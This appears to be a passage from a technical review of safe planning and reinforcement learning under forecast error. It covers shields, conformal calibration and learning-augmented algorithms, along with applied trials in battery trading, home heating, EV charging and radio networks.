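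Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER's expected safety cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. The proof assumes that the initial policy is safe and that the model's range of uncertainty always contains the real dynamics. In five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those in earlier training, SOOPER stayed within its limits throughout. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. Over five runs, it ended with roughly twice the reward of the initial safe policy and kept to the safety limit.

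These results are strong for an unknown but fixed environment, and less reassuring for one that keeps changing. SOOPER narrows its range of uncertainty using all its past data, so after a change that range could be narrow but wrong. In the experiments, it measured uncertainty by how much the predictions of several models differed, but Cao and Bansal's slippery-zone test showed that such models can all make the same mistake.

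The clinic could apply the pessimistic half of this method to its outage forecast, with keeping the charge as its safe policy. The forecast chance of a cut is 1 percent, so selling has a predicted safety cost of 0.01, and the limit is 0.02. If the penalty for uncertainty adds 0.02, the estimate rises to 0.03 and the clinic keeps its charge. This protects its patients even though the real chance was 10 percent, because the estimate only had to exceed the limit. If the real chance had been 1 percent, the clinic would have given up a sale at 30 unnecessarily.

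The optimistic half would not help. The clinic will see the hour-three price whether or not its battery is still full, so it would learn nothing more by taking a chance on that price.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) uses a stricter rule for handing over. Its system, SPOWL, takes the planned action only if its estimated return is at least as high as the safe policy's and its estimated safety cost is no higher. The clinic would never sell under this rule, because even a 1 percent risk is more than the zero risk of keeping the charge. But both estimates come from learned value functions, and SPOWL averages several of them without a penalty for uncertainty. If they all estimate a dangerous action's risk as zero, SPOWL can still take it.

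### Following the forecast only part of the way

Computer scientists have a separate literature on algorithms that use predictions that may be wrong. They judge such an algorithm by its *consistency*, which is how close it comes to the best possible result when the prediction is exact, and its *robustness*, which is how far it can fall short when the prediction is arbitrarily bad.

*Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) applies consistency and robustness to time-varying MDPs, using the ratio of the planner's expected cost to the lowest possible expected cost. An algorithm is $k$-consistent if this ratio is at most $k$ when the advice has no error, and $l$-robust if it is at most $l$ whatever the error.

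Their algorithm, PROP, combines the action $\tilde u_t$ that a learned policy advises with the action $\bar u_t$ of a baseline policy that has a proven worst-case limit. In its simplest version, it moves a fixed fraction of the way from the baseline to the advice:

$$u_t=\bar u_t+\lambda(\tilde u_t-\bar u_t),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much the planner relies on the advice. When the advice is perfect, the ratio exceeds 1 by an amount of order $(1-\lambda)M$, where $M$ measures the size of the action space. When the advice is bad, the ratio can exceed the baseline's limit by an amount of order $\lambda M$. Li and colleagues prove that this version of PROP cannot have a smaller order of loss in both cases.

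In hour two, the clinic's baseline could be to sell for 30, while the preview advises waiting for 50. The clinic cannot sell part of its unit, but it can wait with probability $\lambda$:

| Trust $\lambda$ | Average return if hour three pays 50 | Average return if hour three pays 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 35 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 15 |
| 1 | 50 | 10 |

If the preview is right with probability $p$, the clinic's average return is $30+20\lambda(2p-1)$. A clinic that knows $p$ should therefore trust the preview completely when $p$ is above one half and ignore it when $p$ is below. Partial trust makes sense when the clinic doesn't know $p$ and wants to limit its loss whether the preview is right or wrong.

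The trade-off improves when the advice includes a prediction of each action's total future cost as well as a recommended action. After every step, PROP can compare the old prediction with the cost just incurred plus the new prediction for the remaining steps. If the results are worse than predicted, PROP stays closer to the baseline. Li and colleagues prove that this version achieves perfect consistency and that the extra loss from bad advice shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. Their proof requires a baseline under which the effects of small disturbances fade. The planner also detects bad advice only after it has caused losses, which is too late for a clinic with one unit to sell but could work for an operator who trades all year.

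The same literature covers grid batteries, which wear out a little with each charge and discharge, so the operator needs to know how much future revenue a unit of wear will cost. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (Umenberger and Rasmussen, 2026) studies an operator who receives an untrusted prediction of this cost. Without the prediction, the paper's algorithm estimates the cost from past revenue per unit of wear and corrects the estimate when the battery wears too fast or too slowly. With the prediction, it guarantees total revenue within a chosen factor $1+\epsilon$ of what following the prediction would earn, which is at least 91 percent when $\epsilon=0.1$. Within that guarantee, it acts as robustly as possible. The operator therefore chooses how much revenue to risk losing if the prediction is good, whereas PROP's user chooses how far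 to depart from the baseline.

#### Why the trade-off is hard to escape

*Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (2026) proves that any algorithm for buying energy faces some trade-off. The proof compares two possible futures that start with the same prices and the same advice, which is to buy everything early in equal amounts. The buyer therefore cannot tell them apart until after the early purchases. In one future, the price then jumps to its maximum, so the advice was right, and a buyer with nearly the lowest possible cost must have bought at least half of the energy early. In the other, the price falls to its minimum, so the early purchases were a mistake.

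*On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) points out that an algorithm's worst-case performance can drop from its consistency guarantee all the way to its robustness guarantee as soon as the prediction is slightly wrong. Suppose the clinic sold only when the price reached the forecast peak of 50. If the price peaked at 49, the clinic would never sell. The review *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) adds that this drop can happen even when no algorithm could improve on both guarantees at once. A designer should therefore also check how performance changes between a perfect forecast and a useless one.

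Moon and Hashemi (2024), in *Optimistic Regret Bounds for Online Learning in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*, provide a guarantee that weakens gradually. Their agent receives a forecast of each episode's costs and adjusts its policy a limited amount at a time. In terms of rewards, if $e_i$ is the largest forecast error in episode $i$, then over $N$ episodes of $H$ steps the regret is at most of order

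$$\sqrt{H\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Halving every error halves this expression. With perfect forecasts, regret stays constant however many episodes there are, and at worst it grows with $\sqrt N$, so the average regret per episode still falls to zero.

This result assumes that the agent learns the whole reward function after each episode and that the transition probabilities don't change. It also measures regret against a single fixed policy, which is an easier benchmark. If the agent sees only the rewards it receives, the worst-case expected regret rises to order $N^{2/3}$. In that case, the forecasts must also never be lower than the real rewards, so a forecaster who guesses low to be cautious would violate the assumption.

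### The dispute over caution

Umenberger and Rasmussen argue that worst-case analysis can be too pessimistic in practice, since operators can often make good predictions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, add that policies trained against an adversary may fit the worst case so closely that their performance elsewhere is not guaranteed. The clinic's figures support the case against relying on worst-case analysis. With an allowance of 20 an hour, the clinic sells at once for 20. If it trusts the preview, it earns 50 when the preview is right and 10 when it is wrong, which is better on average if the preview is right more than a quarter of the time.

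The argument for caution is that this average depends on knowing how often the preview is right. Past accuracy is a poor guide if the errors have a common cause. Suppose many new batteries on the grid start selling in the evening, and the clinic's forecaster doesn't yet account for them. The preview might then show 50 every day while the actual price is 10. A clinic that trusted it would lose 20 a day compared with selling in hour two, or 600 over a month. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 would only halve the loss.

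How much caution is sensible depends on whether the planner can detect the error and recover from it. The clinic could notice within a few days that the forecast evening prices are too low, and it could tolerate the money lost in the meantime. It might discover that an outage forecast is wrong only when the power fails. The clinic can therefore use the price preview almost unchanged but plan for a much higher risk of a power cut than forecast.

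### Checking each action before it happens

A *shield* is a safety filter that replaces any action that could lead to an unsafe state, regardless of its forecast reward. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) studies shields that allow no safety violations. Its shield allows an action only if a fallback controller could keep the agent safe afterwards, whichever state the action leads to. This works only if the shield's model includes every possible transition, however unlikely, and the agent starts in a safe state.

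A shield can keep an agent safe but still ruin its performance. Jin and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid, then placed new obstacles across its route. Without a shield, the agent crashed. With a simple shield that replaced unsafe moves with "stop", it avoided the obstacles but got stuck in front of them forever. Their own shield simulates the next few steps, including its own interventions, and uses the results to choose among the safe actions. When this shield looked one step further ahead, the agent reached the goal by routes averaging about 6 percent longer than the shortest. Looking two steps ahead cut the excess to about 5 percent but took roughly 50 percent more computing time per step.

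The simple shield did better in another test, where a gate on the shortest route was closed at first and opened at the third step. It waited at the gate and went through when it opened, while the predictive shield took paths about 6 percent longer than the best path. If the gate had stayed closed, the simple shield would have kept waiting.

If a plan is safe and the shield can verify this, the shield only adds computing time. It becomes restrictive when the future is uncertain. Jin and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that can move one square at a time. After three steps it could be in any of 25 squares, more than half the squares in the grids they used, and a shield that allows no risk has to avoid them all. For the clinic, such a shield would forbid every sale, because a power cut is always possible. To sell anything, the clinic would have to accept some probability of harm, and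 its shield would then depend on the outage forecast.

Chen and colleagues use a second model as a partial solution. Their planner learns a model of how current conditions affect the environment, but a plan must also look safe under a simpler model built from prior knowledge. This check reduced safety violations, especially early in training, when the learned model was still poor. The check helps only with mistakes that the two models don't share.

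### Forecasting conditions and calibrating the error

Tomashevskiy's FC-Goal, the driving system described in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), combines a forecast, a margin for error and an action filter. It sets the margin by *conformal calibration*, which uses the sizes of past forecast errors. For a 95 percent margin based on 99 past errors, it takes the 95th smallest. If the next error comes from the same distribution as the past ones, it will fall within this margin at least 95 percent of the time. This holds even for a poor forecaster, because its larger errors produce a wider margin.

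FC-Goal works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, it infers the driving conditions, such as traffic density and how aggressive other drivers are, from the first few moves.
2. It forecasts the conditions in coming episodes and uses past errors to draw a region around the forecast that should contain the real conditions.
3. It predicts a deliberately low value for the car's clearance at each of the next ten or more steps.
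4. It simulates many possible sequences of steering and braking, and keeps those whose predicted clearance stays above a margin even under the worst conditions it samples from the region.
5. It takes the first action of the sequence that makes the best progress. If no sequence passes, it brakes.

If the real conditions fall outside the region with probability at most $\alpha$, and the clearance at any step is below its predicted low value with probability at most $q$, the car keeps its safety margin for $n$ steps with probability at least

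$$1-\alpha-nq.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, $q=0.01$ and $n=10$, the guaranteed probability is 85 percent. Over 100 steps, the risks from ten such periods add up to more than 1, so there is no longer any guarantee. The result also applies only when the filter finds a sequence that passes, so it doesn't show that braking is safe.

Tomashevskiy tested the system on a simulated motorway merge, using two standard learning algorithms with three random seeds each. The probability that conditions stayed the same from one episode to the next ranged from 1 down to 0.5. At 0.70, Tomashevskiy also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed:

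| Version | Collision rate | Final reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety system | 17.52% | 10.47 | 19.36 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 | 27.52 |
| Constraint based on conditions, no forecast | 2.74% | 10.91 | 16.33 |
| Forecast without calibration | 2.03% | 10.51 | 15.75 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 | 13.78 |

Adding the forecast cut collisions by about a quarter, and calibrating it cut the remaining collisions by nine tenths. In this test, allowing for error in the forecast mattered much more than having the forecast. The full method also had the highest reward, so its caution did not visibly reduce reward here. Its collision rate stayed below 1 percent across all five levels of change, while the rate without it rose from about 5.5 percent to between 16 and 20 percent.

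However, the car got closer to other vehicles. The full method had the smallest minimum distance in the table, and the distance was smaller with the safety system than without it in eight of the ten comparisons across levels of change. Tomashevskiy treats this as a trade-off between clearance and mobility. A car that passes closer to others also has less room if its forecast is wrong.

The evidence is also limited because all the tests used one family of driving simulators, and none varied the forecast error while keeping everything else the same. The paper doesn't report how often the calibrated region contained the real conditions, so the improvement could come partly from the filter being more cautious. No comparison shows how much of the gain a wider uncalibrated margin would have achieved.

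The results for other road layouts also contain an inconsistency. The summary table lists merge collision rates of 14.76 percent without the safety system and 1.88 percent with it, but the detailed merge results average 11.76 and 0.34 percent, the figures in the summary's highway row. Tomashevskiy may have swapped the two rows. If so, the system reduced highway collisions by 87 percent, not 97. The figures at the 0.70 setting match the detailed results and are unaffected.

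### Why calibration can fail after a change

Conformal calibration assumes that the next error comes from the same distribution as the past ones. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) points out that its safety guarantees no longer hold when that distribution changes, for example when traffic becomes denser than it was during calibration. Suppose the clinic's 95 percent margin is 12, based on 99 ordinary days. A preview of 50 then implies a price of at least 38, so the clinic waits. The margin provides no protection if a new source of evening power has pushed the real price down to 10.

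*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound on the damage. If the intended failure rate is $\epsilon$, there are $N$ past errors, and the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions is $d$, the failure rate is at most

$$\epsilon+\frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d-d^2).$$

With $\epsilon=0.05$, $N=99$ and $d=0.1$, this is about 0.24, so a fairly small change can reduce a 95 percent guarantee to 76 percent. Only changes in the errors matter, so if every price rises by 20 and the forecaster predicts the rise, the old margin is still valid.

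The planner can cause such a change itself, because other drivers react to what a car does. Before each new policy goes into use, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the margin by an amount proportional to the largest difference between the old policy and the new one. A planner that changes its behaviour gradually therefore needs less extra margin.

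Even without any change, a margin that is right 95 percent of the time overall can be wrong much more often when the planner relies on it, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. Suppose the margin fails on 5 days in 100, and the preview shows a very high evening price on 10 of the 100. If all 5 failures fall on those 10 days, the margin fails half the time when the clinic uses it to justify waiting.

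The designer can widen the margin to cover every error distribution within a chosen distance of the old one, but a large distance makes the planner very cautious. Rahaman and colleagues reduce the extra caution by measuring something that indicates the change, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce examples of how others behave at each density, calibrate on examples that match the current density, and widen the margin to allow for errors in the generative model. In a simulator of moving agents, their planner kept to its intended level of safety under several kinds of change, while an earlier method with a fixed calibration had more violations. The approach needs a measurable sign of the change, which the clinic might not have for a new power source.

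Another remedy is to give more weight to past errors from conditions like the present ones. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that this requires knowing how the old and new distributions relate, which is hard to determine in practice, especially when many quantities change at once.

Planners can also keep adjusting the margin as new errors come in, as FC-Goal does by using only recent episodes. Rahaman and colleagues point out that such adaptive methods guarantee the intended failure rate only on average over time. The clinic's margin on its outage forecast could be wrong before every serious power cut and still meet a 95 percent target over the year.

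## What has been measured in energy, transport and other applied settings?

Most of the evidence comes from energy, where researchers can compare forecasts with recorded prices and temperatures. In the battery studies below, using real price forecasts instead of perfect ones reduced revenue in a given market by between a few percent and about a third. In two occupied homes, planners that relied on forecasts of weather or hot-water use kept people comfortable, sometimes by using a little more energy.

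Few of these studies report the planner's predicted return. Most compare its realised return with that of a planner given exact forecasts or no forecast, so they measure regret or the benefit of forecasting, but not disappointment.

### What replays, live trials and simulations can show

A replay runs the planner on past forecasts and scores its choices with the recorded prices, so it measures regret directly. However, it doesn't account for how those choices would have changed the prices. If every battery owner near the clinic had sold in the same expensive hour, the price would have fallen, but the replay would still score each sale at the recorded price.

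A live trial includes such reactions, along with events that no model contains, such as someone opening a window. But researchers see only the outcome of the plan they used, so they have to compare it with other days, when the weather or the household's behaviour may have been different.

In a simulation, researchers can run two plans under identical conditions and change only the forecast error, but the reliability of the results depends on how accurately the simulator models the real system.

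### Batteries and electricity prices

Mukherjee and Panda (2026), in *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, replayed the Indian day-ahead market, which sets a price for each 15-minute period of the next day. They modelled a battery that stores 4 megawatt-hours, delivers up to 1 megawatt and loses 15 percent of the energy it takes in. Each day, the planner forecast 96 prices and committed to a full day's schedule. Over 1,158 days from July 2023 to August 2026, the planner would have earned about 6.67 million rupees a year with exact forecasts.

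| Forecast | Profit lost per year (rupees) | Share of best possible profit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three statistical forecasts | 243,000 | 3.6% |
| Best "decision-focused" model | 290,000 | 4.3% |
| Simple regression | 317,000 | 4.8% |
| Yesterday's prices | 414,000 | 6.2% |

A decision-focused model learns from both the accuracy of its forecasts and the profit they lead to. None of the five that Mukherjee and Panda tested did as well as the simple average. Even using the previous day's prices as the forecast captured about 94 percent of the best possible profit, probably because the cheap and expensive hours changed little from day to day.

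The replay also gives a practical example of an error that barely affects the ranking of plans. The battery ends each day with the same charge it started with. If it buys $T$ megawatt-hours, it can sell only $\eta T$, where $\eta$ is 0.85. Adding $k$ to every price therefore changes a schedule's profit by

$$-k(1-\eta)T.$$

If every price forecast is 1,000 rupees per megawatt-hour too high, the forecast profit of a schedule that buys 5 megawatt-hours is 750 rupees too low. The error is the same for every schedule that buys 5 megawatt-hours, so their ranking doesn't change.

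A correction that makes the forecast more accurate can do more harm than such an error. The Indian market has a price cap, so an operator might reduce any forecast above the cap to the cap itself. This can only bring the forecast closer to the real price. But suppose the real prices are 5 in the first period and 10 in the second, the cap is 10, and buying and selling one unit costs 4 in total:

| | Forecast prices | Forecast profit from trading | Decision | Realised profit | Mean squared error |
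|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 7, 14 | 3 | trade | 1 | 10 |
| Forecast cut to the cap | 7, 10 | −1 | don't trade | 0 | 2 |

The original forecast was too high in both periods, but it correctly showed that trading would be profitable. Cutting the second price removed most of the price difference that made the trade worthwhile.

This effect appeared in the replay too. In the first year, one decision-focused model's forecasts were about 2,400 rupees per megawatt-hour too high on average, and cutting them to the cap raised its yearly loss from 564,000 to 652,000 rupees. Over the whole period, the cut made almost no difference on days when it changed less than a quarter of that model's forecast prices, but it cost about 4 percent of the best possible profit on days when it changed between a quarter and a half of them.

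The ranking of the forecasts may depend on market conditions. In a later test of 53 days, when 62 percent of prices were at the cap, the simple regression lost the least, although its lead over the average of three forecasts was well within the margin of error. All these results assume that the battery is too small to affect prices, but Mukherjee and Panda acknowledge that a 100-megawatt plant would.

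Battery replays may also be a poor way to tell good forecasts from bad ones. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices* (2026) shows that forecasts with different errors in their variances and correlations can lead a battery to the same trades. It also warns that a forecast that works well for a one-hour battery might not work well for a four-hour one, because the two depend on different parts of the forecast.

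#### Larger losses closer to delivery

Forecast errors cost more in a German test using data from May 2024. *Optimized Operation of Standalone Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2025) replaced exact price forecasts with those of a commercial provider. In the day-ahead auction, the provider's average error was €10.65 per megawatt-hour, and the battery's revenue fell by about 7 percent, from €41,400 to €38,400. In the intraday auction, where traders adjust their positions later, the average error was €14.94 and revenue fell by about 34 percent, from €24,500 to €16,100. The intraday error was 40 percent larger than the day-ahead error, but the proportional loss was about five times as large. One month of data cannot show whether this pattern is typical.

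After the auctions, German traders can still trade power for each hour until shortly before delivery. In *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets*, Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal (2026) replayed this market with the recorded offers from 2023 and 2024. Their baseline planner has no forecast. It trades whenever the current offers allow a profit and replans as they change. The forecasting planner also predicts the range of prices for the rest of the session, so it can wait for a better price.

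The benefit depended on how long the battery could run at full power. The forecasting planner earned 13 to 42 percent more than the baseline with four-hour batteries, 1 to 27 percent more with two-hour batteries, and less than the baseline with one-hour batteries. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that a longer-running battery is less exposed to a single bad decision. Profits also tended to be lower on days with larger forecast errors.

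The forecasting planner used a stop-loss rule to limit the damage when prices moved away from the forecast, and it gradually stopped relying on forecasts in the last two hours before delivery. Without the stop-loss rule, the largest one-hour battery had to make very expensive corrections to its schedule. The rule prevented the worst losses but sometimes triggered on false alarms, which cost some revenue.

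This replay is more realistic than one that uses a single price per hour, because it includes the higher cost of trading large amounts. But real traders might have changed their offers in response to the largest batteries, which held 100 megawatt-hours.

#### How accurate does a forecast have to be?

A replay can also show the error at which a forecast stops being useful. *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?* (2026) studies a Danish wind farm with an electrolyser, which uses electricity to make hydrogen. The electrolyser's schedule depends on a forecast of the balancing price, which applies when the plant delivers more or less power than it promised. With exact forecasts, the plant would earn €238.3 an hour, 8.4 percent more than the wind farm alone.

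The paper then tested less accurate forecasts while keeping the day-ahead bids, the wind and the real prices the same. The electrolyser's advantage disappeared when the average error reached €46 to €60 per megawatt-hour, depending on the kind of error. An operator can compare this threshold with the average error of a real forecast, but it applies only to this plant and to errors like those tested.

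### Heating and hot water in occupied homes

*Model predictive control lowers barriers to adoption of heat-pump water heaters* (Reyes Premer, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a planner that forecasts hot-water use, run in a three-person house in Indiana. A heat pump uses little electricity but reheats the tank slowly, so many of these heaters have electric heating elements as a backup. The researchers first turned the elements off and set the heater to a constant 48.9 °C. They ended this test after five days because the occupants complained of cold showers. At worst, the water was about 10 °C below the comfort limit of 37.7 °C.

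The planner heats the tank before periods when the forecast shows high water use. Every five minutes, it makes a new forecast for the next 24 hours and a new plan. It uses one forecasting method for the first 20 minutes and two others for the rest of the day. In an earlier test, all three had an average error of about 0.2 litres per five-minute step, but only the short-range method adapted when a shower started and again when it ended. The average error is a poor measure of how well a method forecasts showers, probably because people use no hot water in most five-minute periods.

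With the planner, the water stayed comfortable throughout a 20-day test, even when the occupants used a lot of water four times within four hours. The researchers compared the cost per litre with that of the same heater using its backup elements:

| Electricity price | Length of planner's test | Cost compared with backup elements |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20 days | about 5% higher |
| Higher from 2 to 8 p.m. | 4 days | 22.8% lower |
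| Changing every hour | 5 days | 27.9% lower |

At a constant price, heating cost slightly more with the planner, mainly because it sometimes heated water that nobody used. At varying prices, the planner saved money by heating water when electricity was cheap. These savings are less certain because the tests were short and compared the planner's costs with those on other days with similar water use. Prices followed a fixed daily pattern in one test, and the market operator published them a day ahead in the other, so the trials mainly tested forecasts of hot-water use rather than prices.

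The planner treats discomfort as a penalty, not a separate limit. The penalty for each degree-hour below the comfort limit is ten times the highest electricity price in the planning period, so a forecast price spike cannot make the penalty too small.

The planner also has a penalty for storing water at temperatures that let bacteria grow. The researchers found that this penalty made the planner overheat the tank during long showers, so they turned it off during and just after large forecast draws. A false forecast of a shower can therefore turn off the penalty. A short lapse probably matters little, because the risk depends on the long-term average temperature, but the safety penalty still depends on the same forecast as the plan.

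#### A comfort limit set in advance

In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, Shi and Jones (2026) tested a planner that controls a heat pump using weather forecasts and lets residents decide beforehand how much discomfort they will accept. Every 15 minutes, the planner compares the discomfort so far with this allowance. If some of the allowance is left, it can let the house get slightly cooler to save energy. Otherwise, it aims to keep the temperature above the comfort limit by a margin based on past prediction errors.

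The planner ran in an occupied Swiss house for three six-day periods. The table shows the results converted to the average number of degrees below the comfort limit.

| Allowed shortfall | Realised shortfall | Heating per day | Average outdoor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 °C | 0.058 °C | 83.9 kWh | 6.3 °C |
| 0.12 °C | 0.111 °C | 62.6 kWh | 9.7 °C |
| 0.20 °C | 0.114 °C | 27.3 kWh | 12.6 °C |

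All three runs stayed within their allowances, and the first two nearly used them up. In the second run, someone opened a window and the temperature dropped suddenly, but the planner coped. The third run is weaker evidence because the weather was so mild that the house needed almost no heating for the last three days. The heating figures cannot show how much energy a larger allowance saves, because the weather was warmer in each successive row.

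Simulations of a different house filled part of this gap by varying the forecast error while keeping the weather the same. The planner responded to worse information by using more energy rather than letting the house get colder. With an allowance of 0.08 °C, larger errors in the weather forecast left the average shortfall almost unchanged but raised energy use by about 1 percent. When the temperature sensors were also less accurate, energy use rose by about 4 percent.

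The allowance applies to the average shortfall, so it permits a large shortfall if it is brief. An average of 0.06 °C over six days could come from a single hour at 8.6 °C below the limit, although the planner's other settings make this unlikely.

Another live test, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), reports energy savings of 20.9 percent from a learned heating policy in an occupied house in Indiana. It also reports that the policy took a third less effort to set up than model predictive control. The overall saving does not show how much the household lost through forecast errors.

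### Charging cars that may leave early

A charging station can save money by waiting for cheap electricity, but a car may leave before it is fully charged. *Forecasting what Matters* (2026) tests learned charging policies on recorded charging sessions. Every session has the same known price pattern, so the uncertainty is about when each car will leave. In this report's terms, a wrong departure forecast is a transition error, because the departure determines whether the planner can still charge the car.

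Adding a conventional forecast of departure times almost halved the share of requested energy that the cars did not receive. Knowing the real departure times reduced it almost to zero, so the shortfall that remained with the forecast came largely from forecast errors. A wrong forecast affects the station's costs and may also leave the driver without enough charge for the next trip.

The replay assumes that each driver leaves at the recorded time, however full the battery is. Some drivers might wait a few minutes for more charge, and others might stop using a station that hadn't charged their car enough. Only a live trial could measure these reactions.

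### A policy learned in a forecast radio environment

*RadioDreamer* (Chai and Peng, 2026) tested training in imagination on mobile networks. It trained a world model to forecast radio maps, which show signal strength and interference at each point in an area. These maps change as vehicles and pedestrians move and as base stations adjust their power and antenna tilt. A policy then learned to choose the power and tilt inside the world model, while a separate model predicted the reward for good coverage.

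The training and test data both came from a simulator that traces radio waves through a city. In a street scene, forecasts of signal strength 16 steps ahead were off by about 0.9 decibels on average. In the parts of the map that were changing, the error eight steps ahead was about 2.7 decibels, nearly a factor of two in power. The forecasts got the direction of change right about 80 percent of the time, while none of the other methods exceeded 54 percent. Direction matters because the planner must predict whether a new setting will improve the signal.

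In the same street scene, RadioDreamer's return was 22.5 percent higher than with the default settings and 8.8 percent higher than with the best policy trained without a world model. But when we weight the coverage results as the reward formula does, RadioDreamer scores about 1.67 per step and that policy about 1.60, a difference of only 4 percent. The reported returns and coverage results are also inconsistent for the simpler methods. One that looks only one step ahead scores higher than the default settings on weighted coverage, but its reported return is lower. Chai and Peng do not explain the discrepancy.

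They also do not report the return that the world model predicted for the policy, so their results cannot show whether the policy exploited the model's errors. The higher realised return shows only that any such errors did not cancel out the benefit of planning. The task limited power and antenna tilt but had no separate safety cost, and the policy has not yet been tested on a real network.

### Where errors cost money and where they break limits

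In the battery replays, a wrong price forecast reduced profit but could not overcharge the battery, because the limits on charge and power do not depend on the price. In the homes and at the charging station, the planners had to forecast weather, hot-water use or departure times. Errors in those forecasts can leave someone with a cold shower or a half-charged car, even when the price forecast is correct.

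The planners in the two home trials changed the heating settings without a person approving each change. Fixed rules limited what they could do. The water heater accepted only settings between 43.3 and 60 °C, and the Swiss planner could deliberately relax the comfort limit by no more than 0.5 °C. These rules still work when a forecast is wrong, unlike the bacteria penalty, which depends on the forecast. The occupants were also a safeguard, since their complaints ended the first water-heater test.

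Investigators do not seem to have traced any documented accident to a wrong reward forecast alone. One would expect this if physical limits are separate from the reward, but it is weak evidence that such accidents cannot happen. The live trials lasted days or weeks, and their worst likely outcomes were discomfort and higher bills. Driving is more dangerous, but the motorway tests of forecast-based safety constraints were all simulated. An investigator would also have to distinguish errors in the reward forecast from other errors, such as an underestimated risk of a power cut.
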